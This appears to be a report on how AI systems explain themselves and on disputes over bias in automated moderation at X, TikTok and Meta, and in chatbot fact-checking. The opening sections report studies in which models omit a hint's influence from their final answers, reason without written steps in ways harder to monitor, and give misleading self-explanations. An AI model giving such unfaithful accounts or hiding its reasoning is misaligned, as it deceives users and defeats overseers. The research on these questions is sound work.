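A rough keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers, which are all that most people see. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in the final answer. That seems too strong, because the prompt asked for a choice among four options and did not ask for reasons.

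*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the method itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as deception, since any short account of a decision leaves out some causes. But if someone wants to know whether a supposed professor swayed a chatbot, an account that leaves out the professor's influence doesn't answer their question.

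Some models can also solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their working. 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. When a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, the steps it does write may be a poor guide to how it reached the answer.

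### Reasons without content

An explanation can also satisfy people without telling them anything. In a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher approached 120 people at a library copier and asked to use it first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed if they got no reason and 94 percent agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. The reason "because I have to make copies" gave people no new information, but 93 percent still agreed. Psychologists call such reasons placebic.

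*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people chose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The two groups that got explanations gave the app similar trust ratings, mostly higher than those from the group that got none. Four people in each of these two groups picked the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

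These groups were tiny, and everyone in them had an IT background. If four of the twenty people in the first and last groups would have picked salad anyway, random assignment would have put all four in the same group about 9 percent of the time.

A larger experiment found a weaker effect. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people work out the best age for imaginary retirees to claim US Social Security. After each practice case, one group read useful explanations, such as that people with long lives should claim later. A second group read a placebic explanation, that the best age "produces the most benefits", and a third read nothing. In the test that followed, the average error was 2.5 years with useful explanations, 3.1 with placebic ones and 2.9 with none. The two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, but the placebic group was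 not significantly more satisfied with the practice session than the group that read nothing.

Other experiments found no gain in trust, or even a loss. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), neither real nor random explanations raised people's reported trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that weak explanations led people to underestimate a system's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people judged whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, and fewer of them followed the AI's prediction if it came with a bogus explanation. Shymanski and colleagues also cite a study by Bingjie Liu in which placebic explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had given them.

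So an empty reason does not reliably make people trust a machine. There is stronger evidence that people can be content with an explanation that taught them nothing. Grok's explanation, "inappropriate posts", is nearly placebic because most account suspensions are for that reason, yet The Daily Beast treated it as an admission.

### When self-explanations help

The hint experiments test for what an explanation leaves out. Another test is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this second test to 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease, then explain its answer. Another model would then predict the first model's judgement of a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation.

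They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 84 percent with it, errors would fall from 20 percent to 16 percent, a gain of 20 percent. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

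This is evidence in favour of self-explanations, but the predictors were AI models, and people may use explanations less well. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which people found self-explanations very convincing, but how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they helped predict the model.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were also highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. The stated principle sounded neutral, and only the second case showed that something else had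 determined the model's first choice.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers can check a model's explanation of itself by studying its internal calculations directly. One approach is to change something inside the model and see whether its explanation changes too. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this while keeping the visible text the same, then tests whether the model can report that a change took place and where. If the report varies with the change, it must depend at least partly on the model's internal state.

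A model can describe itself correctly without introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training. The paper also notes that models can misdescribe how they carry out calculations, and that some of their apparent introspection is certainly made up.

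Models sometimes pass such tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model. When the concept was text in capitals, the model could report noticing something "overly intense" and "high-volume". But Song and colleagues found that models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted another model's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that models can have privileged access to their own internal states for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable.

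Training may make a model's account of itself more accurate. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to give explanations that match what interpretability methods find, and reported signs that the models drew on privileged access to their own workings. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), trained explanations tracked a model's behaviour as it changed, even though the training examples stayed the same. A chatbot with this training might explain its own answers more accurately, but it still couldn't report on a decision its owner had made.

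### What the company said beforehand

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents that set out how they want their models to behave. These documents are evidence of what each company intends, and the people at the company who wrote them can be held to them. A model's explanation of its own answer is at best evidence of what caused that answer. Everyone can read the same published document, whereas Grok's account of the suspension changed from one user to the next.

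Another advantage of a specification that predates a dispute is that the company could not have tailored it to the facts, unlike the accounts that persuaders offer in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model. Suppose a chatbot's published specification tells it to present both sides of the abortion debate, and a user posts a screenshot of a one-sided answer. Critics can repeat the question in new conversations, as a researcher could with the city chatbot's line about patience. If nearly all the answers are one-sided, the company has failed to build what it promised or has given the chatbot unpublished instructions.

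Even a perfect match between a model's behaviour and its specification would not show that the specification caused the behaviour, because the model might have behaved that way without it. A company can also write a specification so vaguely that nearly any answer complies. The specification may also be a poor justification for the behaviour, since people can reasonably object to the policy itself.

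### What to do with a chatbot's explanation

In a public dispute, an AI system's explanation of itself can still be useful as a lead to test. If the city's chatbot advises the cleaner not to appeal because her deadline has passed, she can start a new conversation and ask the same question, but give a later deadline. If the advice stays the same over several attempts, the deadline was probably not the reason. She needs no access to the model beyond the chatbot to do this, and the test works whether or not the explanation sounded sincere.

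A chatbot's statements are also part of its conduct. Grok told an AFP reporter that "Musk and xAI are censoring me", and it's reasonable to ask why a company's product would say that, whether or not it is true. But the statement is very weak evidence of censorship, because a chatbot that had learned how people talk about suspended accounts would be about as likely to make it either way. A chatbot also can't give its owner's justification for a decision, which has to come from people with the power to change that decision.

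Nobody could rerun the suspension to test Grok's explanations. The Gaza explanation referred to a post that supposedly caused the suspension, but Al-Sibai, in *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*, looked for the post and could not find it. X's moderation log would probably show which rule the account had supposedly broken and whether a person or a filter had acted. Without such a record, people who suspected censorship could keep quoting the Gaza reply, and people who thought Grok was spreading hate could keep quoting its reply about inappropriate posts.

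## Censorship or malfunction in platform algorithms

Grok's suspension affected one account for about 20 minutes. In January 2026 a similar dispute broke out over TikTok, which had more than 200 million American users. Many of them had to guess whether the company was censoring their videos or its computers had broken down.

### TikTok under new owners

On 22 January, TikTok announced that a joint venture had taken over its US business. American and other investors own 80.1 percent of the venture, and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, keeps 19.9 percent, according to Reuters' *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026). One of the three managing investors is Oracle, Larry Ellison's computing company. NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) describes Ellison as a staunch ally of President Trump and quotes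 Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, as saying that the law behind the sale had effectively let Trump choose the new owners.

Over the next few days, users reported that videos critical of Trump or of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, would not upload or got no views. Some said the same of videos about Alex Pretti, a protester killed in a shooting in Minneapolis. Others could not send private messages containing the word "Epstein", the name of a late sex offender whose past friendship with Trump had become a political issue. Senator Chris Murphy and the singer Billie Eilish were among those who raised concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom spearheads investigation into TikTok for alleged suppression of anti-Trump content*.

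Uploads to TikTok timed out, and some creators temporarily saw zero views on videos that people had watched, according to Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026). TikTok blamed a power outage at a partner's US data centre, which it said had caused a "cascading systems failure". The company said it would be inaccurate to call the problems anything but technical.

On 26 January Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, announced a review of whether TikTok was breaking state law. His office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppressed content critical of Trump, but did not elaborate. Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts* reports that the office told Politico it had tried to send a private message containing "Epstein" and got a warning that the message might violate TikTok's guidelines. According to We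 Got This Covered, TikTok said it had no rule against sharing the name and was looking into why some users had problems.

Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026) listed the review as "under deliberation" that week, and Newsom's office does not seem to have published a conclusion since. Even if the review had found bias, a legal case against TikTok might have failed. Techdirt's *Hey Gavin Newsom! Investigating TikTok’s Moderation Is Just As Unconstitutional* compared the review to Texas and Florida content moderation laws that the site considers flagrantly unconstitutional.

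The research firm Sensor Tower found that people deleted TikTok 130 percent more often from 22 to 26 January than in the previous 30 days. But the number of daily users rose by 2 percent over the same few days.

### Why the two explanations predicted different patterns

A creator whose video about ICE shows zero views can't tell from that number whether TikTok censored the video or the view counter broke. Other people's videos could help distinguish the two, because political censorship should leave recipe videos unaffected, while a power failure at a data centre should affect them as much as political ones.

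Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), an analysis by Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven other academics, used more than 100,000 public videos. They counted posts from 1 to 29 January that mentioned "ice", "alex pretti" or "renee good" (a woman whom an ICE agent had killed), and compared them with posts that mentioned "trump" or "epstein" and with posts about two subjects unrelated to the dispute, "recipe" and "oscar".

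| | If TikTok was censoring politics | If a data centre failed | What the academics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics affected | Political ones | All of them | Posts on every topic, including recipes, fell to almost zero |
| Start | At or after the change of ownership on 22 January | With the outage, early on 25 January | The morning of 25 January |
| Duration | As long as the policy lasted | Until engineers restored the service | Posts about ICE and the two shootings recovered within about a day |

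Total views also fell sharply after the outage and then began to recover. The outage coincided with a winter storm that was causing power cuts across the region where Oracle has three data centres.

This is good evidence that the outage caused the sudden collapse, because censorship would have produced the same pattern only if TikTok had hidden recipes as well. It also suggests why so many people sincerely believed it was censorship. People who posted about ICE saw their own videos fail but probably didn't see the cooking videos that failed at the same hour, and the people who posted those had little reason to use the hashtag #TikTokCensorship.

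An outage does not rule out censorship, because both can happen in the same week. Every topic was close to zero on 25 January, so the outage would have hidden any suppression that day. More useful evidence comes from the days before the collapse and after the recovery, when posts about ICE appeared in large numbers.

### What the data could not rule out

Guinaudeau and colleagues were open about what they could have missed:

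- **Small-scale suppression.** Suppose that people post 10,000 videos about ICE in a day and TikTok hides 100 of them. A drop of 1 percent would disappear in the ordinary variation from day to day.
- **Suppression of one viewpoint.** A search for "ice" finds posts for and against the agency. If TikTok had hidden critical posts while adding supportive ones, the total might not have changed.
- **Other topics.** The researchers tracked only the keywords they had chosen.
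- **A less political feed.** Some users said they saw less politics on their For You pages, where TikTok recommends videos. The researchers had total view counts but no record of what TikTok showed to any particular person.
- **Private posts and messages.** They could not see these at all.

The outage explains the blocked messages less well than it explains the rest of the story. A power failure might stop a message from arriving, but it would be an odd cause of a warning about community guidelines. A filter may have misfired, or somebody may have added the word to a blocklist and then removed it. The governor's test showed that TikTok had blocked at least one such message, but not who or what was responsible. A message containing a dead man's surname also isn't obviously "content critical of President Trump".

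Guinaudeau told NPR that TikTok could say "just about anything related to algorithm changes and we can't verify it". His team could have detected a massive change, such as all political content disappearing, but not a subtle one.

### A bias that vanished on a second count

In April, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) looked for a lasting difference in reach between political sides. For *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, they recorded the public view counts of 2,753 videos every hour for almost four weeks. The videos came from 67 accounts, which they had sorted beforehand by position on immigration enforcement, Trump, or Israel and Palestine. They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

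Across all the hourly readings, one side seemed to have a clear advantage on Trump and on Israel and Palestine. For Israel and Palestine, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 10¹⁴⁰ tries. There was no significant gap when accounts were compared instead of readings.

The hourly readings had made the evidence look much stronger than it was. A video's count at three o'clock is almost the same as its count at two, so the second reading adds hardly any information. About 173,000 readings of relevant videos held only as much information as some 960 separate videos, and those came from a few dozen accounts. To test both methods, Ibrahim and Girmay randomly shuffled the political labels among the accounts, which removed any real bias. Comparing hourly readings still showed a significant bias 95 percent of the time, while comparing accounts showed one 4 percent of the time.

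The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one and posted most of its videos in Arabic. Large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. Anyone who compared raw totals could have mistaken the effects of size and language for political suppression. Such comparisons have influenced politicians. A 2023 report comparing hashtag totals on TikTok and Instagram reached congressional testimony.

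Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that their results rule out moderate-to-large suppression, which seems slightly overstated. In random pairs of one account from each side of the Trump topic, the pro-Trump account had greater reach about 54 percent of the time. But with only 31 accounts, the true figure could be anywhere from 33 to 75 percent. A feed that gave the pro-Trump account greater reach in 70 percent of pairs would be seriously lopsided, and this study could have missed it. The study also began after the sale, so it can't show whether the algorithm changed in January.

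One difference that did hold up was that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view than videos from the other side. Ibrahim and Girmay think this reflects a more engaged audience, which seems plausible, but a feed that showed these videos mainly to committed supporters could produce the same numbers.

### The suspect's dividend

Guinaudeau and colleagues also argue that unfounded accusations can make platforms behave worse. If people will accuse a company of currying favour with the government whatever it does, it may as well do so and enjoy the benefits. They call this the "suspect's dividend", after the "liar's dividend", which is the advantage liars gain when fakes are so common that they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

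The argument depends on how well accusations track guilt:

extra cost of favouritism = cost of an accusation × (chance of accusation if guilty − chance if innocent)

Suppose an accusation of favouritism costs a platform 100 million dollars in lost business. If the public accuses 90 percent of guilty platforms and 10 percent of innocent ones, favouritism costs a platform an extra 80 million on average. If the public instead accuses 80 percent of innocent platforms, the extra cost falls to 10 million, and a government favour worth 30 million would more than cover it. An accusation is then also poor evidence of guilt, with a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1.

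The reasoning is sound, but Guinaudeau and colleagues offer no data to support the argument, and none of the disputes in 2026 tests it. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether platforms that had faced false accusations later behaved worse than similar platforms that had not. That would require reliable evidence of how platforms treat political content, which outsiders mostly lack.

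The effect may be small. Platforms also have to fear leaks by employees and evidence in court, which depend much more than public anger does on what the platform actually did. If the TikTok dispute is typical, accusations may harm a platform so little that there is hardly any deterrent to lose. A false accusation can also push a company to prove its innocence, as Chander hoped when he suggested that TikTok could welcome academic researchers and hire respected liberals.

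### Meta and the errors of 2026

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had to explain several restrictions on politicians and campaigners in 2026, and each time it blamed errors. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes how the company was handing more of its moderation to AI during the same period. By June, language models had replaced people on about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90 percent in some categories by the end of the year.

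On 23 July, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi posted a selfie video promising young people strict action against exam paper leaks. Facebook removed it for five to six hours, according to a parliamentary letter quoted in *PM's video removed from FB* (PTI, 2026). Meta apologised and said it had blocked the post inadvertently because of an operational error (Reuters, *Meta apologises to India for restricting PM Modi's post*, 2026). *Algorithms under scanner* (Singh, 2026) cites people familiar with the company's explanation, who said an AI filter for fake or edited media had wrongly flagged the video.

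India's IT ministry called Meta's explanation "inadequate" (PTI, 2026, *Meta CEO apologises for child abuse, deepfake content; errors in operating platform*). A parliamentary committee also held that the incident could not be dismissed as a technical error (Mehta, 2026, *'Cannot be dismissed as technical error'*). Its members asked who had approved or overseen the automated decision and whether a person had reviewed it. They also asked why harmful material stayed online while the prime minister's video came down (Singh, 2026, *Meta ready to apologise for brief restriction of PM Modi's Facebook post*).

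They had good reason to demand a full record of what happened. Some users in India had seen a notice that blamed a legal request, while others had seen a warning about harmful AI-generated content. A faulty filter for fakes would explain the warning, but it would not obviously explain the notice about a legal request. But the committee was hardly neutral. Its chairman, Nishikant Dubey, belongs to Modi's party, and he threatened to strip Meta of its legal immunity unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised within three days. Dubey also complained that some new protest groups were reaching more people on the platform than the established parties.

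**Lula's campaign.** In September Meta disabled the Facebook page of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. *Meta Blocks President Lula’s Facebook Page and Campaign Ads* (Cunha, 2026) reports that Meta gave his party no justification. Meta blocked the campaign's advertising account on the same day (Cunha, 2026; Ribeiro, 2026, *President Lula campaign says Meta blocked its ad account*).

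In October, Lula's campaign complained to Brazil's electoral court that Meta favoured his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Its examples included a comment calling Bolsonaro a "futuro presidiário" (future prisoner), which Meta's automatic translation had turned into "future president". Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. But the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta's staff had acknowledged in internal messages that the company had restricted Lula's accounts more than Bolsonaro's. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined Meta's explanation.

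The court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or be fined 500,000 reais (about 98,000 dollars) a day. Meta then listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on either campaign's advertising account. Lula won the runoff on 25 October. By early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

On 17 October, the No Kings coalition held protests against Trump across the United States. At about 1:30 p.m., Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account for about 90 minutes. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a very high rate of posting, sharing or commenting had mistakenly triggered an automated system. The coalition replied that, apart from livestreaming, it had posted only a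 handful of times in the previous 24 hours.

The next day Stone instead said that Meta's security systems had detected a tool using the AI model Claude to read profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. Reading many posts is different from publishing many, so at least one of his statements was wrong or badly incomplete. Critics had reason to notice the change, but an honest company may also guess too early and correct itself after checking. The second explanation is specific enough to test, because the coalition's staff would know whether they had used such a tool, and Meta should have logs of it.

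**Angie Nixon.** Ten days later, Instagram suspended Latinos Con Angie, a page that Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. Her campaign was posting from a rally at the time. Instagram told her that the account or its activity broke the rules on "account integrity" and gave her until April 2027 to appeal (Carbonaro, 2026, *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*). The page was back by the next morning, and Meta again blamed its systems, according to Wallace.

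Nixon had demanded an explanation because the election was a week away and, she wrote, "every minute matters". She could not tell from a rule's name what the page had supposedly done, so she had no clear reason to check or dispute, even after the page was quickly restored.

### How to tell an error from a bias

An automated system can help one side by mistake. The translation of "presidiário" as "president" could easily come from software confusing two similar words, but it would still benefit Bolsonaro. Proof that nobody at Meta intended to help him would therefore not show that its systems treated the candidates equally.

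A list of errors that all hurt one side is weak evidence too. Legum names several that affected Trump's critics, including the suspension of Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law. But a list compiled that way leaves out any errors that affected Trump's supporters, and Bolsonaro, whom Trump preferred, also complained of unfair treatment. Legum's report about a Chicago page for tracking ICE is stronger evidence, because the US Justice Department said it had asked Meta to take the page down, and Meta complied. That makes it reasonable to ask whether anyone made a similar request about No Kings, though it does not show that anyone did. Meta did not answer when Legum asked.

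A complete count of errors would help more. If a faulty filter makes ten mistakes in a campaign, each equally likely to hit either candidate, at least eight will hit the same candidate about 11 percent of the time. With 100 mistakes, an 80 to 20 split would almost never happen by chance. The count also needs to allow for how much each campaign posts and for a single fault that hits several linked accounts at once.

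Meta has the figures for such a count, and the Brazilian prosecutors were right to ask how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. The company's claim that its models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers doesn't show this, because the errors could become more one-sided even as their total fell.

### "Shadowbanning is not a thing"

The users in these cases could see that something had happened. When a platform shadowbans users, it makes their posts less visible without telling them, so they are unsure whether anything has happened. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem* recounts that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2020, "Shadowbanning is not a thing."

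Cotter (2023) argues in *Shadowbanning is not a thing* that platforms' denials of shadowbanning can amount to "black box gaslighting". Because people assume that a platform knows its own algorithm best, the platform can make users doubt what they have learned about the algorithm and can weaken credible criticism. For instance, a creator might notice that only her videos about sexual health stop reaching new viewers. If the company denies this, other people will probably believe the company, even if she is right.

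Platforms do reduce the reach of some posts. *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how YouTube and Facebook have acknowledged policies for content that comes close to breaking their rules. Inforrm (2022) explains how companies can admit this and still deny shadowbanning. The companies use the word in an older sense, from internet forums where moderators hid a user's posts from everyone else while the user went on posting. Most people now use it for much milder restrictions, so a denial can be literally true and still mislead them.

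The reply to Cotter is that many suspicions are wrong, and a company that corrects a false belief isn't gaslighting anyone. In a US survey that Ibrahim and Girmay cite, the most common way people diagnosed their own shadowban was a drop in engagement, which 44 percent relied on, but a dull video would cause the same drop. They also cite Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, who repeatedly tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and mostly affected accounts that looked like bots. Folk theories about TikTok's collapse of 25 January were evidently wrong too.

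This reply limits Cotter's argument without refuting it. Shadowbanning can be common enough to matter and still not be the reason a particular video failed. Studies like the one on Twitter can also find only restrictions that are visible from outside, and outsiders cannot easily see when a post is ranked lower in other people's feeds.

If a company would say "not a thing" whether or not it had restricted a post, its blanket denial gives users no reason to change their minds. The word "gaslighting" suggests a deliberate tactic, which is harder to establish. A spokesperson may sincerely be using the old definition, though the creator ends up just as confused. The company would help her more by saying whether it had restricted her post, and under which rule.

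### X's tool for checking restrictions

In August 2026 X published code that affects which posts appear in its For You timeline and announced a tool to show people any labels on their accounts or posts that might limit visibility. According to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026), the company wanted users to be able to find out for themselves whether it was holding back their posts. The release covered the main ranking system and its filters, and made the public code roughly 10 to 15 times larger, as PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat* reported.

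The code shows that X restricts posts and for what kinds of reasons. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) lists labels for spam, violence, impersonation, hateful content and several kinds of sexual material. No label is plainly political, but one for "civic integrity" can limit a post to its author's own profile after a user reports it. X says it keeps this label for critical cases, though a campaigner might reasonably ask who decides which cases are critical.

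The tool itself was less useful at first. *X is testing a tool that will let users see if their* (Bell, 2026) describes it as only a test, and few people had access. Begeek found that it gave testers a raw data file with totals for the past month instead of an explanation for each post. Users need to know which post a label belongs to before they can check whether it was fair. One user learned that two of his posts carried labels for sexual content, which hid them from minors, among others.

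A label is good evidence that X restricted a post, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that X treated the post normally. The ranking system can give a post a low score without labeling it, so someone with no labels and very few views can rule out the restrictions that the tool covers, but not a low ranking. X also withheld some details to prevent manipulation, and did not release its advertising system or other systems outside the For You timeline. It promised to show the code to outside experts, but did not say how it would choose them or whether they could publish what they found.

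According to *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (Washenko, 2026), X added these notices in September. If such a notice names the law and who invoked it, the user can check the law and question whoever invoked it. Some Indians who tried to watch Modi's video learned only that there had been a legal request.

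## Chatbots as referees in political arguments

People who suspect TikTok or Meta of bias are arguing about what an AI system did. X users also ask an AI system to rule on their other political arguments. Anyone can reply to a post, tag Grok and type "is this true?", and the chatbot answers publicly. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has run a similar account. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that Grok typically took 59 seconds to answer in early 2026.

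Nobody has to accept a chatbot's answer, and the person who asks may be trying to convince others. Someone who tags Grok under a senator's post about crime figures may wonder whether the figures are right, or may be sure they are wrong and want the senator's followers to see a correction.

### What people want from the chatbot

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, the first weeks after X built Grok into its conversations. An AI model sorted the requests by purpose. About 37 percent asked for information, and 18 percent asked Grok to verify something. 12.5 percent were part of a debate, with questions such as "Who is right?", and 10 percent were jokes. Harassment, such as "Define woke for this idiot", made up 0.4 percent.

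Most people in the sample asked Grok only once. Repeat users used it for debate in 18.6 percent of their requests, compared with 10.3 percent for one-time users.

A request to verify something can also be mockery, since a doubter and a heckler may both write "is this true?" Wack and Warren used a model to judge whether each verification request was sincere, and it classed 24.4 percent as rhetorical or as not asking anything. Another research team had set aside only about 5 percent of Grok's answers as humorous. The two figures measure different things, and neither team asked the users what they meant.

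People who want to win an argument can also keep asking until a chatbot agrees with them. The Quint's *Can We Depend on Grok or Perplexity to 'Fact-Check' Posts on X?* follows one dispute in which users summoned Grok, then Perplexity, and then reworded the question and got another answer. If each attempt has a one in five chance of producing the verdict a user wants, she has about a two in three chance of getting it at least once in five attempts. If she makes the attempts in private and posts only the last one, her readers can't tell that she made the other four.

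### Who asks which bot

The largest study of these requests, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), collected English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. Its figures changed between versions. The latest version, titled *Fact-checking using AI*, appeared in September 2026, and Wack and Warren report its main results.

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
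|---|---|---|
| Requests to the two bots | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that professional fact-checkers also rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with the fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% (Grok-3) |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The newer count still averages more than 6,000 requests a day. In both versions, people who asked Grok leaned Republican and people who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic.

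The change in the last two rows matters more than the change in the count. In February, Grok's replies on X agreed with the professionals significantly less often than the professionals agreed with each other. In the newer figures the gap is 1.4 percentage points, too small to mean much with 188 posts. Grok-3 therefore did about as well as a fourth fact-checker might have. That is a respectable result, but two professionals rated the same post differently about four times in ten, so many of the posts that people argue about have no verdict that all experts would give.

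The remaining results come from the February version. Democrats and Republicans alike were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts as inaccurate. This is poor evidence that the bots are biased against Republicans, since professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary readers reached the same result in earlier research. It also can't show how accurate each party's posts are overall, because users chose which ones to check.

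When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false, so for about one post in seven, each side of an argument could cite a bot's rating in its support.

### The name on the verdict

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew which bot a verdict came from, their reactions split by party for Grok and not for Perplexity.

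If a chatbot becomes a partisan authority, its verdicts can create new disagreements, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose three readers are each 50 percent sure that a claim is true, and Grok calls it false. The first thinks Grok is right four times out of five, so she lowers her confidence to 20 percent. The second thinks it is right only half the time and stays at 50. The third believes Grok usually gets such claims backwards and becomes more confident that the claim is true. All three reasoned correctly from the same verdict, but they now disagree about the claim as well as about Grok.

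If all three trusted Perplexity equally, its verdict would have kept them together. Such shared trust may not last, though, because Perplexity's users already lean towards one party. A few well-publicised rulings against the other party might give Perplexity's name a political meaning too.

Earlier experiments mostly told people that a fact-check came from "AI", without naming a product. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) describes three of these experiments, with 3,978 participants. Even when participants knew that AI had been involved, fact-checks still helped them tell true claims from false ones. Chae and Tewksbury also report that, in some cases, this knowledge made Republicans see less political bias in the fact-check.

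Other researchers disagree about which party AI fact-checks help most. CU Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) reports that in two experiments from 2020 and 2022, AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both. Hegemann's *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) found that AI fact-checks could do more than traditional ones to stop Republicans from sharing falsehoods posted by other Republicans. One study measured belief and the other measured sharing, which may explain part of the difference. These results are a weak guide to how people treat Grok, which has a famous owner, unlike an anonymous "AI".

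### A left-leaning bot and a right-leaning bot

A referee's name might matter because people expect the referee to be slanted. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested what happens when the slant is real. They built two chatbots on the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and was told to convey left-leaning principles, and the other used right-leaning outlets and principles. Participants saw examples of each bot's sources, such as *Mother Jones* or Breitbart.

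In the first experiment, 412 American adults rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then discussed four headlines with one bot and four with the other, and rated each headline again. The table shows the average change in trust.

| | Bot gave the correct verdict | Bot gave the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True headline | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| False headline | −0.78 | +0.45 |

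Participants mostly followed the bot's verdict whether or not they shared its politics. The bot's politics mattered mainly for true headlines that were far from participants' own views, where a bot that seemed politically distant raised trust less than one that seemed moderate. False headlines showed no such pattern.

In the second experiment, 293 other people each chose one bot for all eight headlines. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning bot, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Trust again moved towards the bot's verdict, slightly more when the verdict was correct.

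These results seem more hopeful than the party split over Grok, but the two bots rarely had reason to contradict each other. He and colleagues required both to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and both labelled 80 to 91 percent of headlines correctly. The experiments therefore tested the effects of slanted sources and wording more than those of opposing verdicts. The bots also had no public history, whereas many people who see Grok's name already have an opinion of Elon Musk.

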